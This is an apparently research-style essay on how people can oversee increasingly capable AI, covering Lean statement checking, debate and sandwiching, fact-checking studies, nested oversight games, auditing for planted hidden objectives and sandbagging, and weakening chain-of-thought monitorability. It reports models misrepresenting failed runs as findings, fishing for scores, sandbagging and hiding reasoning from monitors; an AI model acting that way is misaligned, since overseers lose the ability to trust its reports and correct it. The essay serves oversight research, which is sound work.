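Some mathematicians object that nobody in their field asked for these results. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes a statement to this effect from the Association for Human Mathematics and rejects it, comparing it to asking who requested Ramanujan's identities. The dispute is about who has authority over the direction of mathematics, not about who would choose better problems.

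Choosing good problems may also depend on practice at solving them. Anderson describes mathematical research as hours of working through examples, guessing at intermediate results, finding out why they are wrong and "carving out the right definitions". People learn which questions are worth asking through much of this work. A generation that leaves it to models may become worse at choosing problems, even if the models don't improve at choosing them. The AI systems have been this strong for only a few months, so there is no evidence on this yet.

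### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can verify every step of a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the stated theorem follows from the definitions, so people don't have to look for errors in an argument that might run to hundreds of pages. They still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the intended mathematics.

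If someone translates Goldbach's conjecture into Lean and forgets the words "greater than 2", the formal statement becomes that every even number is the sum of two primes, which is false because 2 is not. A model could disprove it in one line, Lean would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reporter could write that AI had refuted Goldbach. Other slips are harder to see. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a formula that looks exactly like one in a textbook can mean something different.

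Checking a theorem's statement is one of the best ways for humans to check a superhuman system, because a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. The paper on the zeta function is 199 pages long, but its formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard definition from Lean's main library. Leech and colleagues remark that this leaves little room for rigging. A mathematician who couldn't produce or even follow the proof could still read those nine lines carefully in an afternoon.

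People still have to read the results. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, put the share of papers with checkable proof code at about 45% in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Leech and colleagues also reported that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

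The model often does the translation too. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's description of an earlier release in August, which says that people used the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts and that the model then formalised them. The model that found the proof therefore also wrote the statement that Lean would check. A misunderstanding of the problem could easily appear in both the proof and the statement, and Lean would not detect it.

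The check is also harder when the definitions are new or disputed. OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, runs to 1,147 pages. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the Lean version while the written proof remained unreleased. Computer verification makes the proof trustworthy, but experts still have to judge whether the formal theorem captures the physical question, and it would be better if the company did not choose them.

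Even if each statement is easy to check, there could be too many for people to read. Left to Solve, a website that invites people to set their AI agents to work on open problems, lists 57,410 problems, of which 1,939 already have a statement in Lean. A proof checker, not a person, decides whether a solution counts. At an hour each, one expert could read statements for OpenAI's 372 problems in about nine weeks, but would need almost 29 years to read statements for every problem on the website.

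### Judging which work matters

Agents that do research also need to judge which projects are worth doing. Two results for GPT-6 Astra from October 2026 show how far this judgment can lag behind the ability to solve problems. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) cites a test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. Astra got 98% of the final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Several answers that the physicists first marked wrong turned out to be correct.

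The other test came from Epoch AI, which gave models tasks from its own work. In Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), *We tried to automate Epoch*, Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could generate, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Astra had misunderstood what the number measured, even if it calculated it correctly. A person who asked why so many runs were empty would have caught the mistake without being better than Astra at mathematics or programming.

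#### Testing research taste

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement more directly by asking models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals. Four researchers separately scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt confident and gave scores, out of five, that differed by at least two points.

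The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed on 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 probably did worse than another researcher would have and may have done little better than guessing.

The model scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about four of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. If so, the models took the problem as given, while the researchers judged whether the work was worth doing.

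But TASTE measures agreement with researchers, so a model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. There is no independent record of which proposals were better. The researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion, and 77% after discussion and the removal of less confident judgements and close calls. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Expert reviewers in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* were wrong about which untested ideas would hold up, so the researchers' judgements in TASTE may be wrong too.

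An alternative is to use what happened later. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations and tests whether models can predict the order. If $C$ is the number of citations a paper has received by time $t$, its citation velocity is

$$V(t) = \frac{dC}{dt}$$

Citation counts don't depend on a panel's opinion of untested proposals. But fashionable topics also attract citations, and a paper that prevented a disaster by discouraging a bad idea might get very few.

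### Which gaps are closing

Epoch AI repeated its office test in November with newer models, which gives some indication of whether the gap is closing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. But Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1 in October. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%, the same as its predecessor. The gap therefore narrowed quickly for one company's models and hardly at all for the other's, though the two versions of the test may not be exactly comparable.

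Epoch had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on its first attempt. The weaknesses that remained in November were mostly in judgement. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a bad sign for plans to have models review each other without human help.

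Scores on TASTE have not improved. Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). Two scored near chance and one scored below it. The test used too few pairs to show that models got worse, but the results give no sign that better problem-solving brought closer agreement with researchers.

AI models may not get steadily better at understanding what a person wants, either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes that model as better than earlier ones at handling ambiguous instructions and at asking questions when the answer could change the outcome. Its successor seems to be worse at understanding users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what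 an AI grader will rate highly. The first source is a company's description of its own product and the second is one commentator's summary of early reactions, so neither is strong evidence.

In one example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of tests built around a tax adviser's work, a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a valuable tax break, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. An experienced adviser would probably have raised this, because clients often don't know which questions to ask. But once developers notice such an omission, they can train a model to look for deadlines, just as KataGo's developers trained it on positions it had misjudged.

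Several of the other gaps each rest on a single measurement. Epoch has published one comparison with one human invention, and the safety agents beat one group of researchers on one set of failures. Si and colleagues' two studies cover one model, now more than two years old.

Hardly anyone has measured how well people or models choose problems. Researchers could give mathematicians and models the same area of mathematics, ask each to pose new questions, and see a few years later which questions had led to useful work. Testing how well mathematicians check formal statements would be quicker. Researchers could plant small mistranslations among a few hundred Lean statements, count how many errors the mathematicians catch and how many correct statements they reject, and see whether a second model does better.

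## 2018 to 2026: oversight methods that depend on human judgement

Nobody has time to read tens of thousands of formal statements, and most AI work has none. Researchers in scalable oversight therefore try to reduce how much a person has to judge. For example, someone might choose between two arguments instead of working out the answer. These methods still require the person to get something right that the AI could get wrong.

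### Debate and sandwiching

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed *debate*, one of several methods *Confirmation bias* lists for letting a weaker judge supervise a stronger system. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a person who could not answer it alone decides which is right. The hope is that she will spot the flaws in a false argument more easily when an equally capable opponent attacks it. The method depends on her judgement, so it fails if a clever falsehood persuades her as easily as the truth.

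Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that one or two turns of debate did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues conclude in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), from these and later tests, that debate helps only when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Typically, the debaters have read a passage that the judge can't see, and they can quote from it. A superhuman system's advantage might instead come from long chains of reasoning, and a quotation would not settle a dispute about those.

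In a *sandwiching* test, non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts who know more than the model then check the result. The non-experts have to get good answers out of the model without relying on it blindly. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early test of this kind, in which people chatted with an unreliable model before answering. They did substantially better than either the model alone or people without it.

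Stronger models have made this harder to repeat. Jain and colleagues note that CriticGPT, a model OpenAI built in 2024 to find mistakes in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Sandwiching also needs experts who are better than the model. No such experts exist for a superhuman task, so nobody can tell whether the non-experts succeeded.

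### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) describes Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments as a kind of sandwich, in which the AI was better at checking facts than the human raters but worse than expert fact-checkers. Jain and colleagues published the results in October 2025.

The raters came from an online platform, and the researchers had screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They judged whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. More reliable raters had already labelled the sentences, and the researchers treated those labels as the truth.

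The AI fact-checker split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. They took its most common verdict as its answer and the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence. If 31 of 50 valid runs called a sentence accurate, the fact-checker's confidence was 0.62.

#### Letting people decide the uncertain cases

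The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to how often it was right. Jain and colleagues therefore accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used a majority vote of human raters on the other 280 sentences.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual people | 75.1% | – |
| Majority vote of people | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
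| AI, with people deciding the uncertain sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

On the uncertain sentences, people got about 200 right and the AI about 169. The roughly 30 extra correct answers raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Although people were less accurate than the AI overall, they met the condition for a team gain because they were more accurate on the cases they decided.

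The researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, so the reported gain is probably a little too high. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

The table also implies that most of the errors left after routing were in sentences that no person had reviewed. The AI alone made about 236 errors, about 111 on the uncertain sentences and 125 on the rest. The best arrangement left about 167 errors, and three quarters of them were in the unreviewed sentences.

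One scoring rule may understate what people can do for oversight. When raters answered that they could not assess a sentence confidently, the researchers counted the answer as wrong. In practice, that answer could be a useful signal to send the sentence to an expert.

#### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

The researchers then tested what help to give the raters. They formed ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked unaided, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output.

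On the 280 uncertain sentences, unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time. People who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were right 73.3% of the time. No other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement.

The reason becomes clearer if we look separately at the sentences the AI judged correctly and those it got wrong. When the AI was right, evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised it to 86%. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdicts did significantly worse than unaided people, who scored 61.5%. Those who saw only the evidence scored 64.0%, but their advantage over unaided people could easily be chance.

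The AI's verdict was wrong on about 40% of these sentences. Jain and colleagues suggest that seeing a verdict draws people towards the AI's answer whether or not it is right, but that a quotation can still be useful when the AI has misread it, because people can draw a different conclusion from it. They could not confirm this explanation because they sorted the sentences by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was good.

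The most useful information to show reviewers may depend on how often the AI is right in the cases they review. The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial did best when they saw GPT-4's reasoning, but GPT-4 was usually right in that trial.

The AI still selects which evidence people see. If its search misses the one page that contradicts a sentence, a careful reader of its quotations will probably miss the error too. The reader brings a fresh reading of the evidence, but this does little good if the evidence is one-sided.

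One of the ten groups tested a short form of debate. Its members saw two full reports from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. Seeing both reports neither misled people when the AI was wrong nor helped them when it was right. The AI had no training in arguing both sides, and the two reports together were twice as long as any other kind of help, so people may have ignored them.

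#### Help that stopped helping

For the best arrangement in the table, the researchers collected new ratings from people who could all see the evidence. Individually, these raters were right on 75.1% of the uncertain sentences, but majority voting raised this to 84.5%. Their mistakes must therefore have been partly independent, even though they saw the same quotations.

In a third round, unaided individuals from the same pool were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Anyone from the earlier rounds could take part again, so some of these raters had practised. When a majority of them decided the uncertain sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3%. Showing the raters evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

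Part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% may therefore come from practice rather than the evidence, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge. The large improvement among ordinary people is encouraging, but the AI they were helping stayed the same throughout, so the study doesn't show whether people could improve fast enough to keep up with successive versions of an AI fact-checker.

### Sampura Research

Some of Rishub Jain's colleagues at Google DeepMind found the small advantage over AI alone discouraging, but he thought he had only begun to explore what was possible. In May 2026 he left the company and founded Sampura Research with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. The nonprofit studies how people and AI can oversee AI together. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has given or pledged it about $11 million.

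Sampura plans to spend its first six months building better judges and comparing human, AI and mixed judges on a leaderboard. It then wants to work on specifications too, because even a perfect judge will approve bad behaviour if the specification leaves something out.

Its founders argue that researchers have neglected human strengths. Most studies of scalable oversight replace human judges with language models, partly because this is faster and cheaper and partly because many researchers expect the human role to shrink. The founders expect people's strengths to complement AI's for many years, and think that trusted people add a layer of defence that fails in different cases from the AI.

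Jain and colleagues gave two further reasons in their 2025 study. AI judges might one day sabotage the rating process, so people should not rely on them entirely. People are also the authority on their own preferences, and an AI is unlikely to know what they want in a completely new situation without asking them. A reader who replied to Bridgers and colleagues disagreed with part of this and expected AI to become good at predicting human behaviour in new contexts. If so, people would still have the right to decide, but they would less often tell the AI anything it hadn't predicted.

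One commenter on Sampura's plan asked how a leaderboard could score judgements about cultural bias or dependence on AI companions, on which reasonable people disagree. The commenter also worried that improving judges against a fixed score would recreate the specification problem, since the score could leave something out too. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, thinks the field relies too heavily on general benchmarks and wants tests for particular uses, much as regulators approve a drug for a particular illness. Jain and Jacob accept that AI alone may be the best judge of AI.

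#### Early results

Shi and colleagues, at Sampura and other institutions, found that rules for choosing between people and AI gained nothing on average. Their study gives some support to the founders' case, because a person was a more independent second judge than another model. The correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies.

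It was difficult to help people without losing that independence. Shi and colleagues adapted two kinds of help from Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. In the first, raters saw a model's three best answers with short reasons, in random order and without the model's confidence. In the second, the model divided the task into parts, completed the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

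The list of answers was meant to make it easier for raters to reject the model's first choice when it was wrong. In cases where the first choice was wrong and another listed answer was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on a set of tasks about deception and 16% on a set about values. They were usually persuaded by a wrong answer, even though they did not know which one the model preferred.

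Dividing the task left people with less to do than intended. On questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers instead of supplying their own.

Both kinds of help made raters worse at spotting danger. Without help, groups of three correctly judged 89.7% of a set of detailed, unsafe plans by AI agents, compared with 81.2% when they had the list of answers and 84.9% when they divided the task. With help, the groups were more accurate on safe plans, which would reduce false alarms, but an overseer might not want to miss more unsafe plans in exchange. The comparison was observational, so differences between the raters may account for some of the change.

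### Specialists who rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* describes a method that requires much less of each person. The method is for questions that no single expert can answer because they draw on several fields. Suppose a question has $K$ possible answers, each belonging to a different specialist's field. The researchers choose a specialist and ask whether the correct answer lies in her field. If she says yes, they have the correct answer. If she says no, they can rule out one answer and check whether the AI chose it.

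Let $e$ be the AI's error rate and $h$ the share of cases in which it chooses an answer that a specialist has ruled out. If the specialists are equally likely to rule out each of the $K-1$ wrong answers, then

$$h = \frac{e}{K-1}, \quad\text{so}\quad e = (K-1)\,h$$

Without the right answers, the researchers need more judgements. The estimate from $n$ ruled-out answers has variance $e(K-1-e)/n$, where $e$ is the AI's error rate and $K$ is the number of possible answers. If an expert gave the right answer each time, the variance would be $e(1-e)/n$. For an AI that is wrong 12% of the time, matching the expert's precision takes about 4.4 times as many judgements with five possible answers, and about ten times as many with ten.

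The method also becomes more sensitive to human mistakes as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time on questions with five possible answers, and specialists rule out the right answer in 1% of cases. The AI will then choose a ruled-out answer about 1.24% of the time, mostly because the specialist was wrong. Multiplying by four gives an estimated error rate of about 5%, five times the true rate.

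The assumption that specialists rule out every wrong answer equally often may also be false. A cardiologist might confidently rule out a heart problem in a patient with a broken wrist, but hesitate if the patient has a lung disease whose symptoms resemble those of a heart problem. Mistakes between neighbouring fields would then be the hardest to detect.

This method doesn't require creativity. Each specialist answers a narrow question about her own field, and the method can combine thousands of such answers. But if the right diagnosis is missing from the list, every specialist can correctly answer no without realising that the question was badly framed.

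### How oversight changes with the capability gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how well weaker overseers cope with stronger opponents. They used four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from winning. Language models played both sides, so the results are only indirect evidence about human overseers.

Each model had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Engels and colleagues also gave each model two ratings for every game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The Elo formula then predicts how often a given overseer beats a given opponent.

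They assumed that a model's rating in a game depends on its general rating $g$ in three stages. Below some level $g_1$ the model cannot play properly, so its game rating stays at a minimum $E_1$. Between $g_1$ and $g_2$ the game rating rises in a straight line. Above $g_2$ the model has nothing more to gain:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g - g_1) & g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_1 + \alpha(g_2 - g_1) & g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

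The slope $\alpha$ measures how much a model improves at the game as its general ability increases, and it can differ between overseers and opponents. If opponents have the steeper slope, overseers fall behind even when both sides become more capable at the same rate. Opponents had the steeper slope in the game where one model hid a malicious function in a program and another had to find it. In the other three games, overseers gained more from general ability.

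#### Chains of overseers

Engels and colleagues used these curves to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every step must succeed, so the chance that the whole chain works is the product of each step's chance of success.

A chain of overseers can work better than a single step, but only if the task already favours the overseer. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer, and both roles have a slope of 1. If overseers and opponents of equal general ability are evenly matched, one step succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each, or 6% together, so adding a step lowers the chance of success. If the task instead gives overseers a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58%.

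For a gap of 400 points, the researchers estimated the chance of success in each game with the best number of steps.

| Game | Overseer's task | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a secret enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

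Debate looks much safer than the other three games partly because a judge who chose at random would be right half the time, whereas random players would almost never win the others. The rates generally fell further as the gap widened.

The results on a set of questions about common misconceptions were more favourable to debate. More capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at winning. A skilled judge may therefore cope with very persuasive debaters. However, the models improved because developers built better ones, and the finding helps human judges only if people can make similar improvements.

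Engels and colleagues note that their games are simple and that the malicious functions were often obvious to people. A person might therefore do better than the models' success rates suggest. But a human overseer's abilities would stay roughly fixed as AI improves, so she could directly supervise only the first model in a chain. Trust in every later model would depend on her judgement of the first. If she wrongly trusts it, the later steps cannot be relied on to correct her mistake.

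### Searching for planted flaws

In an audit, people look for dangerous tendencies in a model, usually before its release. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of its May 2026 report, treats audits as one of three parts of oversight, along with monitoring models in use and investigating incidents. To test auditors, researchers can plant a flaw in a model and ask them to find it without telling them what it is.

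In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and gave it to four teams. Three found the objective. The fourth had access to neither the model's internals nor its training data, so the teams' success probably depended on access as well as insight. Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent, which succeeded in 13% of attempts, or 42% when the researchers combined the findings of many investigations.

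AISI published the results of another auditing game in December 2025. It tested ten methods for detecting *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from ordinary ones.

In these exercises, some people invent a flaw and others form hypotheses about what it might be. Because the inventors know what the flaw is, they can give auditors the clear feedback that overseers of superhuman systems usually lack. But the exercises measure how well auditors find the kinds of flaws that people thought to plant, so a good record is weaker evidence that auditors will find a flaw that a model develops and nobody has imagined.

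### When models write down less of their reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. An overseer can read it for signs that something is wrong.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that developers now typically use one AI agent to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. People then depend on what the monitor flags, and on the records still being informative when they investigate an incident.

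*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's full report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

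Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when the researchers told them to, although this was still hard to sustain over tens of thousands of words. The test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that were better at predicting text could solve more problems without written reasoning. Some later stages of training could also give models more control over what they wrote. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

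This would weaken a human check even if people remained as perceptive as they are now. A mathematician can still verify an answer when a model hasn't shown its work, but someone who wants to know why an agent repeated an experiment six times may have only the six results to go on. Epoch AI's researchers could recognise that the two models were repeating training runs to fish for a good score partly because one model had described the runs that way.

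### When the experts' answers are wrong

Most tests of oversight assume that someone has the right answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) show in *TheoPhysEval* how this assumption can fail. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on 50 problems, and the physicists who supplied the problems also supplied the solutions. Most of the problems extended known results by established methods, and the researchers graded only the final answers.

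At first, several more of Astra's answers appeared to be wrong. The researchers checked these answers and consulted the physicists, who found subtle mistakes in their own solutions. Once these were corrected, Astra's answer was right in each of these cases. An automated analysis also found two problems whose wording left a choice of conventions open, so people had made mistakes in writing the questions as well as in answering them.

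The experts' advantage shrank as the models got better. Some weaker models made mistakes an expert would have found obvious, such as using formulas for five-dimensional spacetime in a problem about four dimensions. Claude Opus 5.5, the second-best model, made subtler errors. Astra failed only one problem. It asked for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution relied partly on a play on words.

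If four of the 50 solutions in the answer key had stayed wrong, an AI that answered 49 problems correctly could have scored as low as 90%. Training a model on those solutions would have rewarded it for repeating the physicists' mistakes. It is harder still to find out whether the experts or the model were wrong on questions of research taste, as in TASTE.

The physicists recognised their mistakes once they had a reason to look, so their judgement was still useful. But the AI's answers exposed the physicists' errors, which is the reverse of human oversight. The errors also came to light only where Astra and a physicist disagreed. If both had made the same mistake, the researchers would have marked the answer correct and had no reason to examine it again.

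## Whether the evidence from games applies to overseeing general AI

The physicists whose answer key GPT-6 Astra corrected were in much the same position as a grandmaster whose engine rates his move as a mistake. Machines have been stronger than human chess players for about twenty years, and some people use the players' experience to predict how human oversight of AI in general will go.

### The argument from chess

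The argument starts from freestyle chess tournaments, where a few good teams of people and engines seem to have played better than engines alone. Engines then took over most of the people's work, until nobody could detect a human contribution in the results. General AI systems are now improving at many kinds of work, as engines improved at chess. By this argument, the people who check these systems' work should expect to be useful for a while and then to add nothing.

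Dario Amodei has applied this reasoning to programming, citing the precedent of a person checking a chess engine's moves. Slashdot's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI and Software Engineers Are in 'Centaur Phase'* reports his view that the centaur phase in software may be "very brief". But his forecast was about jobs rather than safety.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a more general version in *Cyborg Periods* (2023). They expect each domain to go through its own transitions, with a period between them when people and AI together do better than either alone. A commenter on the post suggested telling the periods apart by asking how a fixed budget would best be spent.

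| Period | Who does best | Best use of $1,000 | Examples given in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | People | All on people | Alignment research, high-level organisational decisions |
| Cyborg | People and AI together | Some on each | Programming, visual art, trading |
| AI | AI, with or without people | All on AI | Chess, Go, shogi |

Kulveit and colleagues write that in an AI period the human contribution is "negligible to negative", but that some domains may never reach such a period. They also think cyborg periods could be pivotal even if short, because people working with AI will have more power than before and may not be able to change course later. They suggest that one way to reduce the danger is for alignment research to progress faster than AI research generally.

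The budget test shows that "negligible" can mean two different things. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which proposes testing models together with people, writes a team's performance as $Y = f(K, L)$, where $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ is minutes of human time. If a unit of computing costs $r$ and a minute of human time costs $w$, the AI period has begun when, even at $L = 0$,

$$\frac{1}{w}\frac{\partial f}{\partial L} < \frac{1}{r}\frac{\partial f}{\partial K}$$

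A person can improve the work and still fail this test, because the same money spent on computing would improve it more. Another commenter guessed that chess had already reached this point. The answer also depends on whether $Y$ measures average accuracy or the prevention of serious harm.

### How good is the precedent?

The evidence that human-machine teams first outperform machines alone and later lose that advantage comes mostly from chess. Kulveit and colleagues write that Go also had a cyborg period, but they cite no result. The pair game at Wuzhen did not compare the human-AlphaGo pairs with AlphaGo playing alone, and Go had no equivalent of chess's freestyle tournaments. Even in chess, it is hard to date when the teams lost their advantage, and one reader of the post struggled to find evidence for or against the claim that people are obsolete there. One game is weak evidence of how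 long a team advantage would last elsewhere.

The results of chess teams also measured how much people could improve an engine's play, which is different from overseeing it. People who can no longer improve an engine's play may still recognise some of its errors. For example, an amateur who would add nothing to KataGo's play in ordinary games can still recognise its mistakes in a ring attack.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that a whole domain may be too large a unit for the forecast. They put alignment research in the human period in 2023. By 2026, AI agents could beat researchers at reducing measurable safety failures, but models still did poorly on tests of research taste. Oversight could split in the same way, with an AI becoming better than people at finding malicious code long before it is better at deciding whether a product should exist.

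### What games leave out in people's favour

#### Someone has to set the goal

The rules of chess define winning, so a centaur team never has to specify its engine's goal. In conference slides, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He also argues that "most tasks aren't like chess". Chess players are limited by how much they can calculate, and a machine can calculate far more. He thinks people face intrinsic limits in writing, and limits of knowledge in medical research. An AI cannot calculate the result of a drug trial that nobody has run.

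*We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* gives a similar explanation of why machines win at chess. The human brain is fairly good at the game's strategic patterns, but chess is orderly enough that trillions of precise calculations also help.

If this is right, AI may not get as far ahead of its judges in writing or medicine as engines did in chess. The argument is less reassuring about programming and mathematics, where calculation matters more. Humans can also lose an advantage in judgement, as they did with pawn structure in chess. *ai is not normal technology*, a May 2026 reply to Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor, compares how their argument may age to the history of chess. It also argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already proved false or soon will.

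#### Judging can be easier than producing

The chess record could understate how well people can oversee AI in fields where answers are easier to check. Finding two whole numbers that multiply to 8,051, for example, takes some trial and error, but anyone can check 83 × 97 in a minute. If oversight were always like this, a person could supervise a system far more capable than herself. In chess, checking a move is usually nearly as hard as choosing one, because a player has to work out what follows from a quiet move to decide whether it is bad.

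An overseer often has to establish that something is absent. An engineer who is told that line 40 of a program contains a backdoor can check that line. But to approve the program, she has to be confident that it contains no backdoor anywhere, including kinds she has never seen. This can be harder than writing a safe program herself.

#### Open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their own tests, frontier agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. This is a success for human judgement, but the reviewers were judging work worse than their own, so it doesn't show that they could find the flaw in a paper that was better than any they could write.

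Where people can verify success easily, a proof checker or a set of tests can often do much of the checking, so human creativity matters less. People still lead in the work they find hardest to evaluate. If AI overtakes them there too, they will lose their advantage in the tasks for which they have no reliable test. The rapid improvement of Anthropic's models on Epoch AI's office tests suggests that this might happen soon.

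In open-ended work, people can catch an AI's error because they have information that it lacks. A manager, for example, may know that a customer is about to cancel, or that two colleagues no longer speak to each other. Chess doesn't offer this advantage, because both partners in a centaur team see the whole board. The advantage lasts only until someone gives the AI the same information, and companies have good commercial reasons to do so.

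#### Institutions can slow things down

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without being like a separate species. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the systems themselves, so an AI cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Kapoor and colleagues likewise expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. They give the example of clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and safety risks.

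Time alone may not help an overseer much. Correspondence chess players have plenty of it, yet they add very little measurable value to their engines' play. A clinical trial helps because it tests the drug on patients, which can expose an error that nobody noticed in the AI's reasoning. It can do this even if the people running it have no original ideas about what might be wrong.

Kapoor and colleagues want to speed up drug testing, and they ask what prevents drugs from being tested in computer simulations. Faster testing could save many lives. But if a simulation shared the AI's mistaken assumptions, a bad drug that the AI recommended would pass the simulation too, so what we choose to speed up affects how independent the remaining checks are of the AI.

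Developers also have some choice about whether AI works with people. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that total automation is only one direction AI could take, and that too much research pursues it. The Stanford lab similarly argues that if researchers measure only how well models do human tasks, developers will improve models at those tasks and not at working with people. Engine championships had this effect in chess because they reward programs for playing well alone.

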